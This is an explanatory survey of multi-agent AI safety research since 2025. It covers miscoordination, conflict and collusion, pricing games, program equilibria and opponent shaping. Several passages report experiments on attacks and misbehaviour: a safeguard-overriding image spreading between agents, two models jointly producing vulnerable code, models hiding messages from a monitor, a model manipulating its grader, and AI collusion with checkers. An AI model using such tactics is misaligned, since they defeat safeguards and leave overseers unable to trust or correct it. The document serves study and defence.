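# Research programmes on multi-agent AI safety at laboratories and nonprofits since 2025

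## What multi-agent risk means and who was working on it before 2025

Multi-agent AI safety is the study of what can go wrong when AI systems interact with one another, even if each behaves acceptably on its own. It is a small branch of AI safety, which has mostly studied one system at a time and the people who build or use it. Multi-agent research draws heavily on game theory and economics because people, firms and states have long faced many of the same problems, such as working out who gains by breaking a deal and when a threat is credible.

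An agent here means an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and taking actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study by Australia's Gradient Institute (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes a loop in which a language model plans a step, the software around it carries the step out, and the model takes in the result and plans again. A model that answers a single question and stops is not an agent. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that can affect what the others do or know. Reid and colleagues include agents connected through a shared document or calendar as well as through direct messages, and they count two running copies of one design as two agents.

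Multi-agent risk depends heavily on whom the agents work for. When a programmer gives a large job to a coding tool such as Anthropic's Claude Code, the tool may start several subagents to carry out parts of it. They all serve the programmer, and one organisation can set all their permissions. In a multi-principal system, the interacting agents serve different principals, such as a buyer and a seller or rival banks, and nobody controls all the agents. Reid and colleagues further divide these systems into shared platforms, where the participants have agreed on rules, and the open internet, where no central authority binds anyone and strangers distrust each other by default.

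### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The usual names for multi-agent failures come from the Cooperative AI Foundation's report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025). The report sorts failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to act together successfully. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to avoid a crash. They can pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, but they may crash if each follows a different rule.

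Conflict means that agents with different goals reach an outcome worse for them than an available agreement. This is broader than the everyday meaning, since it includes a lake that several fleets have fished empty as well as wars and lawsuits. In economics, conflict is any outcome that falls short of the Pareto frontier when the parties' interests partly overlap. An outcome lies on that frontier if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse.

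Collusion is cooperation between agents that people want to compete or act independently. Price-fixing is the classic case. A second example would be an AI system that covers for another system whose work it is supposed to check.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as models get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion. In both, the agents' goals are at odds with the outcome people want, so more capable agents may make the problem worse.

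### Two sellers and a price

Suppose two shops sell the same product, and each leaves its pricing to an agent. Each agent picks a high or low price without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the first shop's profit, and the second is the second shop's.

| | Second seller: high | Second seller: low |
|---|---|---|
| First seller: high | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| First seller: low | 12, 4 | 6, 6 |

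If the rival sets a high price, the first seller earns 12 by pricing low and 10 by pricing high. If the rival sets a low price, the first seller earns 6 by pricing low and 4 by pricing high. Pricing low therefore earns 2 more whatever the rival does, and the rival can reason the same way. Both price low and earn 6 each, although they would each earn 10 if both priced high. Game theorists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium because neither seller can gain by changing only its own price.

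These payoffs make the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) uses such "social dilemmas", of which this is the best known, to model failures of cooperation. It distinguishes two reasons not to cooperate. Greed is what a player gains by exploiting a cooperative partner (12 − 10 = 2), and fear is what a player saves by not cooperating when the other player doesn't either (6 − 4 = 2). Both are positive here, so even a seller with no wish to cheat has a reason to cut the price, which is fear that the other seller will.

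But shops set prices repeatedly, which changes their incentives. If each agent keeps the high price until the other undercuts it, and then charges the low price permanently, undercutting gains an extra 2 once but loses 4 in every later round. The high price therefore holds as long as each seller values profit in the next round at least one third as much as profit today. Two learning systems could reach this outcome by trial and error, without communicating and without any programmer intending it.

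The high price is good for the sellers because, by the definition above, the low-price outcome was a conflict between them, and the high price ends it. But the buyers pay more, and they and any competition authority would call the same outcome collusion. Whether cooperation between agents is a success or a failure therefore depends on who else has a stake in the outcome, and can't be judged from the agents' behaviour alone.

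Pricing algorithms may already have colluded at German petrol stations, where adaptive pricing software spread from 2017. Hammond and colleagues report an investigation that found margins rose by 28% in markets with two stations and by 9% across all markets with more than one. They consider this strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted in ways that led to collusion, though this is inferred from margins and nobody observed an agreement. The software was far simpler than a current language model.

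None of this requires a badly behaved model. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) define AI alignment as the problem of ensuring that an AI system behaves well by the values of some other entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Suppose engineers solved this problem completely for each seller. Each agent would then faithfully pursue its own seller's profit, which would still drive both to 6 in a single round, or drive the buyers' price up over many. The sellers' interests were opposed before they had agents, and alignment does not change that. Hammond and colleagues make the general point that aligning agents with different actors does not prevent conflict if the actors' interests diverge. One could try to align every agent with humanity as a whole, buyers included, but a seller has little reason to pay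 for such an agent. A more modest hope is that sellers who mean to obey competition law will want agents that refuse to fix prices, though buyers would then be protected only to the extent that sellers are willing to obey it.

### The agendas of 2020

Computer scientists had simulated groups of interacting agents since the 1970s. In 2020, three research agendas connected this work to concerns about advanced AI, each from a different starting point.

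Clifton's came first, in January, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit that aims to reduce s-risks, meaning risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Clifton writes about catastrophic failures of cooperation between AI systems powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Clifton begins with a puzzle from the study of war, which is why rational parties ever fight when fighting costs both sides. One old answer is that some prizes can't be divided. For example, two countries might dispute a territory worth *d* to each, where the first would win a war with probability *p* and war costs each side *c*. Fighting is worth *pd* − *c* to the first country and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* to the second. If both trust a war simulator, they can let a single draw from it decide who gets the territory. Each country's expected value then rises by *c*, to *pd* for the first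 and (1 − *p*)*d* for the second.

An indivisible prize is therefore a weak explanation for war, which leaves two better ones. Either each side has private information about its own strength and a motive to misstate it, or the sides can't make credible commitments, meaning promises or threats that others have reason to believe. AI might change both. A program could let a rival inspect its workings, or alter itself so that it has to do what it promised. Clifton also sees a danger in this, because the same methods could make threats binding. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, and the first to visibly throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at once, they crash. AI systems, or the people who run them, could have the same reason to rush to commit before their rivals do.

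In June, Critch at Berkeley and Krueger in Montreal followed with a paper concerned with human extinction. They classify situations by the number of human parties delegating and the number of AI systems they delegate to, and observe that safety research had concentrated on one party with one system. They doubt that this case would last. Once somebody builds a powerful system that serves one party well, outsiders will want a share of control, and the creators may disagree about what to do with it. The creators will also have reason to sell copies, and rival groups will have reason to build their own systems.

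Critch and Krueger consider whether that calls for technical work in advance. An optimist, they suggest, could cite the Montreal Protocol, which banned ozone-damaging chemicals 14 years after scientists discovered the harm, as a sign that people might manage many AI systems through ordinary diplomacy. Their example for the pessimistic view is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which competing firms' trading algorithms produced together. They decline to forecast and recommend preparing anyway. Even so, twelve of their twenty-nine research directions concern one party and one AI system, and only four concern multiple parties and multiple systems.

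In December 2020, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, published the agenda that gave the field a name, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They call alignment a "vertical" problem, between an agent and the principal above it, and focus instead on "horizontal" problems, between several principals whose preferences all count. They take those preferences as given and ask what skills would let the parties do better together. They identify four: understanding the other side, communicating with it, making commitments that hold, and building institutions such as norms and laws.

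They also complained that their own field focused too much on pure conflict. AI's celebrated victories in chess, Go, poker and StarCraft all came in contests where one side's gain is the other's loss, which leaves no room for cooperation. By a rough keyword count, 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers were to work on such contests, compared with 2% in economics. They argued that real life is seldom purely competitive and that most possible games aren't either. They conceded that cooperative skills can also do harm, since a group that cooperates well can use its strength to exclude or coerce others.

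*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* led to the creation of the Cooperative AI Foundation, according to the paper's page on the site of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Dafoe's institute at the time. Dafoe and five co-authors announced the foundation in *Nature* on 4 May 2021, with a $15 million commitment. It was incorporated in Britain on 30 June, according to the Charity Commission's *Governing document* entry. The first list of prospective trustees on the foundation's site included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic. Clifton has since joined Dafoe on the board, so two of the three agendas now have an author helping to run the field's main dedicated funder.

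### What changed from 2025

For some years, researchers had few real agents to study. As late as February 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that groups of advanced agents were "relatively rare". Then AI companies began to sell agents that work through long tasks unattended, and common protocols and payment systems let agents with different owners interact.

It is unclear how often agents meet in practice. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that in mid-2026 companies rarely connected agents to one another on purpose. Most ran internal assistants or tightly restricted customer-service agents. But multi-principal systems seem to be emerging without anyone having decided to build them, because consumer agents such as OpenClaw, which people can run without a compliance department's approval, have started to appear as "users" of companies'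 services.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that developers do not currently train language-model agents to handle competing or adversarial agents, and have not yet applied methods from earlier multi-agent research to frontier systems. Loupia (2026) writes in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* that a buyer's agent may soon haggle with a seller's over a second-hand bicycle, and that Anthropic has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

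Experts now treat multi-agent risk as its own category, though they disagree about what kind of risk it is. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one respondent fears that people will lose track of millions of interacting agents. Another sees multi-agent systems more as a catalyst for other dangers than as a danger in themselves.

The research programmes differ in a similar way. The Center on Long-Term Risk is still concerned with catastrophic conflict and now puts much of its effort into safe Pareto improvements, changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever strategies they would have used. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind worry in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) that a vast agent economy could emerge unplanned and spill over into the human one. Governance institutes concentrate on agent infrastructure,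 the shared technical systems outside the agents that shape how they interact. Many safety researchers would give all of this lower priority, because nobody yet knows how to make even a single advanced model reliably safe.

| Organisation or group | Danger it puts first | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Miscoordination, conflict and collusion among advanced agents | Research that advances cooperative skills faster than skills useful for deception or coercion |
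| University groups | Agents that cannot sustain cooperation when interests partly clash | Game theory, new training methods and simulated test environments |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Catastrophic conflict between powerful AIs, including threats carried out | Safe Pareto improvements, alongside work on the character that models acquire in training |
| Google DeepMind | An unplanned agent economy, with systemic shocks and wider inequality | Markets designed in advance, with auctions and shared missions |
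| Governance institutes | Harm from agents that nobody can identify or trace to a responsible party | Agent IDs, credentials and incident reporting |
| Advocates of single-model safety first | A model that acts against its own principal or the public | Alignment, testing and control of each model |

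## The Cooperative AI Foundation's case that interaction creates its own risks

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's main statement of the problem, Hammond and colleagues note that developers test AI systems one at a time, although customers will run them among other systems that react to what they do. They expect these interactions to become common because agents that act without waiting for a person have an advantage over those that wait. Companies will therefore want agents, and as the number of agents grows, they will meet more often.

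One of their examples, which is deliberately trivial, is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and lets its user choose later. That suits the user, and a developer who tested the assistant alone would see nothing wrong with it. But if everybody's assistant does the same, the restaurants fill up with bookings that hardly anyone means to keep, and no single assistant is to blame for the harm.

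Hammond and colleagues give three reasons why it is not enough for each system to behave well in isolation. The first is that principals' interests may clash, as in the example of the price-cutting sellers. The second is that errors too small to matter in one system may compound as they pass through many. The third is that a group of agents may have abilities or goals that none of its members has. They also doubt that companies will deal with these risks unprompted, because everybody would benefit from safer interactions and so each company has a reason to leave the work to the others.

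The report leaves out any risk that would arise in much the same way with a single system. This excludes the alignment of individual agents, which the report says is no less important. The report also acknowledges that it neglects almost all the benefits of having many agents, such as spreading AI's gains more widely or keeping a service running when one agent fails. It therefore can't settle whether a world with many agents would be more dangerous than a world with one very powerful system.

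Its 44 authors come from universities, nonprofits and AI companies, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to a note on the first page, authorship does not imply endorsement of every claim, or endorsement by an author's employer, so the long author list is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks.

### Seven risk factors

Miscoordination, conflict and collusion are types of failure between agents. Hammond and colleagues also identify seven "risk factors", conditions that can cause these failures and that depend little on the agents' exact goals.

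The most familiar source of risk is information asymmetry, where one agent knows something relevant that another doesn't. Suppose an agent is selling a bicycle that is worth 20 to its owner. The buyer would pay either 40 or 100, but the seller's agent knows only that the two are equally likely, and it has to name one final price. A price of 40 always sells and gains the owner 20. A price of 100 gains 80 but sells only half the time, for an average gain of 40. So the agent asks for 100, and half the time there is no sale, although any price between 20 and 40 would have left both sides better off.

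That is a conflict in the report's sense, and neither agent made a mistake. The buyer's agent could say that its principal can't pay more than 40, but it would have a reason to say so whether or not it was true. A more capable seller's agent would still ask for 100, which is why Hammond and colleagues doubt that general progress in AI will solve such problems. Agents may also deliberately widen the gap in knowledge. The report gives the example of a simulated trading agent that was trained only to maximise profit and learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, misleading other traders about the state of the market.

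Network effects arise from who is connected to whom. In one experiment the authors cite, researchers simulated up to a million agents that could read images, and gave one agent a doctored image containing instructions that overrode its safeguards. The image spread to other agents through routine exchanges. The number of steps needed to reach the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size. For example, if the number of infected agents doubles every round, ten rounds reach about a thousand agents and twenty reach about a million. Messages passed between agents can also cause miscoordination without an attacker. If an instruction changes slightly each time it is passed on, members of the same team may end up working towards different goals. Because many agents run on the same few models, a weakness in one model can also affect every agent that runs on it at once.

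Selection pressures determine which behaviour survives, both in training and when people choose which models to keep using. An agent rewarded for beating others has a reason to harm them even if it gains nothing else. The report cites an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a repeated social dilemma over several generations and could inherit strategies that had worked well in earlier ones. Groups of Claude agents cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 agents began at around 70% and declined, while Gemini agents were erratic and often below 60%. Hammond and colleagues consider the models similar in ability, so they attribute the difference to disposition. The less cooperative groups ended in conflict, in the sense that everyone in them could have done better. The models date from 2024, and the ranking may be quite different now.

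Destabilising dynamics occur when agents keep adapting to one another. Suppose one bookshop's program always charges 25% more than a rival's, and the rival's always charges 1% less than the first. Either rule is harmless against a fixed price, but together they multiply the price by about 1.24 every round, so a $100 book passes $1 million in the 44th round. Something like this happened on Amazon in 2011, when two pricing programs raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million.

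Hammond and colleagues' serious example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, which Critch and Krueger had also used. The US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and trading volume was almost eight times that of the same period the day before. The example is imperfect because, as Hammond and colleagues acknowledge, later studies concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. To show how feedback could lead to conflict, they cite a war game in which AI agents ran eight nations. All five language models tested escalated to some degree, even when the scenario started neutral and peaceful options were available.

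The commitment and trust factor can create risks both when agents can't make binding commitments and when they can, as Clifton had already warned. Agents that nobody trusts will miss deals that would have helped everyone, but a way to bind them to their promises can also make their threats credible. Ransomware, for example, works better if the criminals can guarantee that a victim who pays will get the files back.

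The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the leadership could no longer order one. A system that people could easily overrule would have been a weaker deterrent, but the same rigidity would have made a false alarm very hard to stop and could have led to a war neither side wanted. Keeping a person in charge helps only if the person steps in. In Iraq in 2003, the operators of an automated American missile defence system had one minute to override it and decided to trust it. It shot down a British plane, killing both people aboard.

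Emergent agency occurs when a group of AI agents acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has. Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation bots on a social network, each built only to raise engagement or filter out unwanted posts, which together shift the users' politics as steadily as if that were their purpose. Of the seven factors, this one has the least evidence. Hammond and colleagues know of no example among advanced agents, and the nearest they offer is a swarm of simple robots, modelled on termites, that built large structures without central control. Yet their table of cases also lists the German petrol stations under emergent agency. Emergent agency could lead to collusion, since no single pricing program is designed to form a cartel but the programs together may behave like one.

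The last factor, multi-agent security, covers attacks that require several agents. In an experiment the report describes, Jones and colleagues paired a highly capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker model that refuses less. An attacker can split a harmful job, giving the difficult but innocent-looking parts to the first model and the plainly harmful but easy parts to the second. On one task, producing vulnerable code, each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, but the two together succeeded 43% of the time, a risk that a safety test of either model alone would have missed.

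Poor security can also let agents collude without being detected. In another experiment, one model had to hide a message for a second model in ordinary-looking text while an equally capable model monitored the exchange. GPT-4 got the message through undetected 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, while the much older GPT-2 couldn't do it.

### The driving and news experiments

Of the report's thirteen case studies, three come from history and seven from other researchers' work. Hammond and colleagues ran the remaining three themselves, for risks where they could find no historical example or existing result.

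The first experiment concerns miscoordination between drivers. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, training each further on a small, specialised set of examples. One copy learned American traffic rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle. The other learned Indian rules, which the researchers took to require pulling over to the left. GPT-4 wrote the examples, and people reviewed them.

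In each simulation, an ambulance approached from behind on a two-lane road. A version of GPT-4 that can read images described the scene to both drivers, and each driver then chose an action such as "move to right lane". A simulation counted as a failure if the drivers' conflicting moves blocked the ambulance. The American and Indian models failed in 31 of 40 simulations, while two copies of GPT-3.5 without the extra training failed in 2 of 40.

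The experiment neatly shows that two competent drivers with the same goal can still get in each other's way. But its design almost guaranteed that outcome, because the authors taught one driver to go right and the other to go left and gave them no chance to agree on a side. The comparison also changes two things at once, because the ordinary models had neither the extra training nor the clashing rules of the specialised ones. A better control would have been two drivers both trained on the American rules. If that pair had rarely failed, the clash of conventions would clearly be to blame. The authors call the experiment simple and say that it may not reflect real driving, which involves complex sensors and continuous control.

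The second experiment tested what happens to facts when one model after another rewrites a story, as might happen if news sites used AI to paraphrase each other. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions, with answers, about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote every article repeatedly, each time in a different style, such as a humorous version or one for teenagers. After each rewrite, a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 answered the ten questions from the new text, and GPT-4 marked the answers.

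About 96% of the answers were correct at the start, but fewer than 60% were by the eighth rewrite. If every rewrite lost the same share of the answers that were still correct, that share would be about 6%. An editor who checked any one rewrite might well accept a loss that small, but the losses compound over eight rewrites.

The numbers don't show how much of the loss was falsehood, since an answer could be wrong because a rewrite had changed a fact or left it out. Leaving a fact out is a much milder fault in a humorous version for teenagers. The case study's title also mentions bias, but the study measured only correct answers and relies on a separate study for the claim about bias. It also didn't compare the models with human journalists, who lose details too when they rewrite each other's work.

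In the third experiment, a model that had read about ways to manipulate language models sometimes tried them on another model that was grading its work.

All three experiments used models that were already old in February 2025, probably because some of the case studies came out of a 2023 hackathon. According to *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, a paper on the same problem, toy experiments with current language models can't provide robust evidence about how advanced agents will behave in the real world either. The driving and news experiments are best read as illustrations that a mechanism can operate, without showing how often it will.

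### Whether the taxonomy predicts anything

A sceptic could accept every case in the report and still question whether the scheme could be proved wrong. The report describes its seven factors as "neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive", so almost any accident between agents will fit at least one of them, and a new factor can be added for any that doesn't. The scheme also gives no probability for any failure and no indication of which will come first.

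The three failure modes have sharper definitions, but they do not cover five of the thirteen cases in the paper's table, including the flash crash, the infectious image and the rewritten news. Of the other eight, five count as conflict, two as collusion and one, the driving experiment, as miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues anticipate these omissions and reasonably say that some harms come from agents' incompetence or vulnerability, not from what they are trying to do.

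The foundation's case contains one real prediction, in a footnote, that better models should ease miscoordination but may worsen conflict and collusion. The hidden-message experiment fits this, since the better models were better at evading the watcher. But the researchers had told those models to hide a message, so the result concerns what models can do, not what they are inclined to do. The word "may" also makes the second half of the prediction hard to refute. A fairer test would be to run successive models through the same games and see whether failures between teammates become less common while failures between rivals do not.

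The foundation has since made a stronger claim in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), which discusses three security incidents in which several agents contributed to the harm. Anderson writes that "None of this was unanticipated" and supports this with the report's warning that groups of agents could combine or collude to develop dangerous capabilities or goals.

The warning came before the incidents. In *New Report* (2025), the Cooperative AI Foundation post that launched the work, Hammond wrote that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. If agents had spread widely and nothing of the kind had followed, the report would look worse today. Still, a warning this broad is easy to fulfil. The report names settings in which agents might collude, such as markets and schemes where one AI oversees another, and some conditions that make collusion easier or harder.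 But it gives no date or probability, and Anderson picked the incidents after they had happened. They are good evidence that the warning was about a real problem, but much weaker evidence that the seven factors are the right way to divide it up.

The taxonomy is best defended as a guide to choosing remedies rather than as a tool for prediction. Hammond and colleagues call it a first step and say that others still have to identify the specific causal pathways by which the harms would arise. A measure that fixes one kind of failure may worsen another, so an engineer who doesn't know which kind has occurred could easily do harm. Communication is the clearest example. It helps agents that share a goal, because one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow, since nobody has a reason to lie. It achieves little in the bicycle example, where each side has a motive to mislead. If two sellers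 are supposed to compete, a regulator would want to close any private channel between them.

I find no comparable defence of the seven factors in the report, beyond their use as a checklist of things to test. 

### What the foundation did next

Hammond and colleagues end with three priorities, which they call evaluation, mitigation and collaboration. Evaluation means testing how models behave together, for example whether they manipulate one another or can jointly bypass safeguards that stop each of them alone. Mitigation includes secure protocols for interaction between agents, and ways for agents to reward each other for cooperating. Researchers had so far tried such rewards mostly in simple simulated games. Collaboration means learning from people who already deal with many interacting parties, such as financial regulators.

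The Cooperative AI Foundation soon had doubts about testing models by putting them in a simulated dilemma and watching whether they cooperate. Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, and a contrived scenario is easy to recognise. Its *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* (2025) proposes measuring the components of cooperation separately instead, including both what an agent can do and what it tends to do.

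Apart from its grants and a contest for cooperative agents, much of the foundation's other work has gone into training people. In 2024 it held its second summer school, after which 74% of attendees said they felt more motivated to work in the field. It also chose its first 16 PhD fellows. Tilli's *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (2025) says there were 150 applicants, but the foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2025) reports 177 applications. The higher figure is probably right, because the foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) describes the next round's 240 applications as a 35% increase, which matches 177 and not 150.

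Three of the first 16 fellows had co-written *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, and one of the three worked for the foundation, which suggests how small the field was. The second round had 14 places. One of the new fellows planned to study the circuits inside models that let agents coordinate covertly. Another planned a simulated environment for studying interacting agents, with decoy agents that tempt the others to collude.

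The Cooperative AI Foundation continued its summer schools, with more than 65 participants in Marlow, England, according to its *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (2025), and 45 in Toronto in August 2026. It also supported a three-month fellowship for ten researchers in Cape Town, described in its *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* (2026).

It is hard to tell how much this work has improved safety. Participants' motivation at the end of a summer school is a weak measure, and Tilli concedes that the foundation's work takes years to produce results and that its impact report therefore mostly lists activities.

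By 2026 the foundation was less sure that advanced agents were years away. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), an advertisement for its first chief executive, states that these agents were entering society much sooner than expected, and that the foundation might have to change its activities, its research priorities and even its basic understanding of what cooperative AI means. That September, Fernández Ashman's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (2026) announced that Brigit Goebelbecker would take the job in October. Goebelbecker had spent two years working on strategy at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, while it grew from dozens of staff to hundreds. The announcement presents Hammond, the research director, as part of the team Goebelbecker would lead.

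Hammond's priorities had already become more specific. At the Toronto summer school, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026), Hammond singled out multi-agent evaluations, the detection and prevention of collusion, and "agentic inequality", the worry that people with stronger agents will take advantage of people with weaker ones. The recap does not list miscoordination among these areas, as one would expect if the footnote is right that better models will largely solve it.

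## University groups' work on cooperation through game theory and learning

Much of the technical research on cooperation between AIs happens in universities. The groups there think researchers can analyse cooperation and, to some extent, engineer it. They also think software agents could cooperate in ways that people can't. An agent might, for example, read another agent's reasoning or run a copy of it to see how it reacts to an offer. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies the case where one agent has another's source code and can simulate it to learn what it will do, which may make trust easier to establish.

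Vincent Conitzer's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University works on game theory for advanced agents. Jakob Foerster's lab at Oxford, FLAIR, studies agents that learn alongside other learners. The Cooperative AI Foundation helped set up both labs with grants that began in 2021. Zhijing Jin in Toronto and Max Kleiman-Weiner at the University of Washington put language models into simulated dilemmas and measure how well the models cooperate.

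### Programs that read each other's code

In the earlier example, two sellers earn 10 each if both price high and 6 each if both price low. If only one prices low, it earns 12 and the other earns 4. In a variant of this game, each seller submits a program that can read the other program's code before choosing a price. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a simple program for such games, known as CliqueBot, which here would charge the high price if the other program's code is identical to its own and the low price otherwise.

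If both sellers submit CliqueBot, the codes match and each seller earns 10. If the first seller switches to a program that charges the low price, the codes no longer match, so the second seller's program also charges the low price and the first seller earns 6. If the first seller switches to a different program that still charges the high price, it earns only 4. The second seller faces the same choice, so neither gains by changing only its own program. Game theorists call such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

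A seller cannot get the 12 because the rival's program detects the change before setting a price. Each seller has made a conditional commitment, a promise to cooperate if the other has made the same promise. This works only if the code each seller shows is the code that runs.

Readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two programs that always charge the low price are also in equilibrium. Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced program equilibrium in 2004, proved that programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each side at least what it could secure alone, which is 6 in this example. One seller could therefore insist on a deal in which it charges the high price only a third of the time while the other always charges it, for average profits of about 11.3 and 6. The sellers still have to bargain over which deal to commit to, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's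 safe Pareto improvements are meant to limit the damage when such bargaining fails.

Exact matching is also fragile. If another company writes a CliqueBot with one variable renamed, the two versions will not match and both will charge the low price, even though they otherwise behave identically.

One fix is a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. A result in logic shows that two such programs will cooperate, even though each needs a proof about the other, provided they can search through long enough proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) puts much of this theory into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In practice, it may be impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do.

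FOCAL's researchers therefore prefer simulation. Oesterheld's program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, until one cooperates outright and every program up the chain copies it. This takes 19 simulations on average. A rival that always undercuts would earn 12 in 5% of cases and 6 in the rest, or 6.3 on average, so it would do better to cooperate and earn 10.

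With three players, each simulation can start nearly two more on average, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, so that they all stop at the same point.

Language models can already take part in such games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would keep cooperating with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time, even with the strategies' names hidden. The researchers then had a model, Kimi K2, write programs and revise them after reading its opponent's previous one. When they simulated competition between types of agent in this game, a population of cooperative agents and a population of agents instructed to deceive were each stable, so being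 able to read code did not reliably drive out deception.

### Cooperating with something similar

Companies are unlikely to publish their models' inner workings, so researchers have asked how little agents need to know about each other to cooperate. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), by Oesterheld, Conitzer, Foerster and others, proves that a single number measuring the agents' similarity can support the same cooperative outcomes as full access to each other's code.

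Suppose both sellers price high, and the first believes that if it undercuts, the second will too with probability *b*. Undercutting then earns 6 with probability *b* and 12 otherwise, or 12 − 6*b* on average. That is less than the 10 it earns when both price high if *b* exceeds one third. Philosophers disagree about this reasoning because the first seller's choice is evidence of what the second will do but doesn't cause it.

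In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how a partner's similarity affects whether language models cooperate. They gave nine models a similarity score for their partner, from 0% to 100%, before a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Six went from never cooperating at 0% to always cooperating at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated at any score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at higher scores. The researchers took only ten samples at each score, so small differences mean little. Gemini and Claude models also responded to scores that were pure noise, so an agent might be able to win a partner's trust by faking similarity.

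Duclaux and colleagues worry that too much cooperation could lead an AI to collude with another AI that checks it. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, programs could sustain more cooperation when they could learn more about each other. A designer may therefore want agents to be transparent to each other so that they trade honestly, but may want to limit what they can learn about each other when one must inspect the other honestly.

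### Shaping what the other side learns

CliqueBot's behaviour is fixed before the game starts. FLAIR is better known for work on agents that are still learning, especially opponent shaping, in which a learner accounts for how its actions change what its opponent learns.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, explain why it matters whether an agent accounts for its opponent's learning. An ordinary learner treats the other player as a fixed part of its surroundings. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two such learners each find that defecting is to their advantage, and they end up defecting on each other. A shaper can learn to reward cooperation now because doing so trains the other player to cooperate more later. LOLA, a method Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, builds the opponent's learning rule into the agent's own updates. Two LOLA agents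 playing each other arrived at tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. But LOLA has to know how the opponent learns, and it looks only one update ahead. A later method, M-FOS, removes both limits by treating the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game.

Garcia Segura and colleagues, at University College London, adapted this idea to a small language model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. An ordinary learner updated after every 20 rounds, while the shaper updated only after 100, so its training rewarded it for the lasting effects of its behaviour on the other learner. Two ordinary learners playing each other ended up with 1 point each per round. When a shaper played an ordinary learner, the shaper earned 3.96 points per round and its opponent 0.10, because the shaper had in effect taught its opponent to keep cooperating while it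 defected.

The same method helped both players in the Stag Hunt, where two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but each can settle for a hare alone. Ordinary learners averaged 1.30 points, but when one player was a shaper, both earned 3.96. Shaping can therefore be used to help a partner as well as to exploit one.

The experiment also required the opponent to retrain on its encounters. Most commercial models don't do this while in use, but they do adapt within a conversation. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) is about this faster kind of adaptation. Its agent predicts what the other player will do from the game so far and simulates 15 rounds ahead before it chooses a move.

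Christian Schroeder de Witt, FLAIR's first postdoctoral researcher, has since led an Oxford agenda on multi-agent security. It aims to protect networks of agents against threats that arise or grow when agents interact, such as secret collusion and attacks that spread between agents. Security researchers assume that some agents, or the people behind them, will cheat, so their work complements FOCAL's search for conditions in which cheating brings no advantage.

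### Sharing a lake and a common pot

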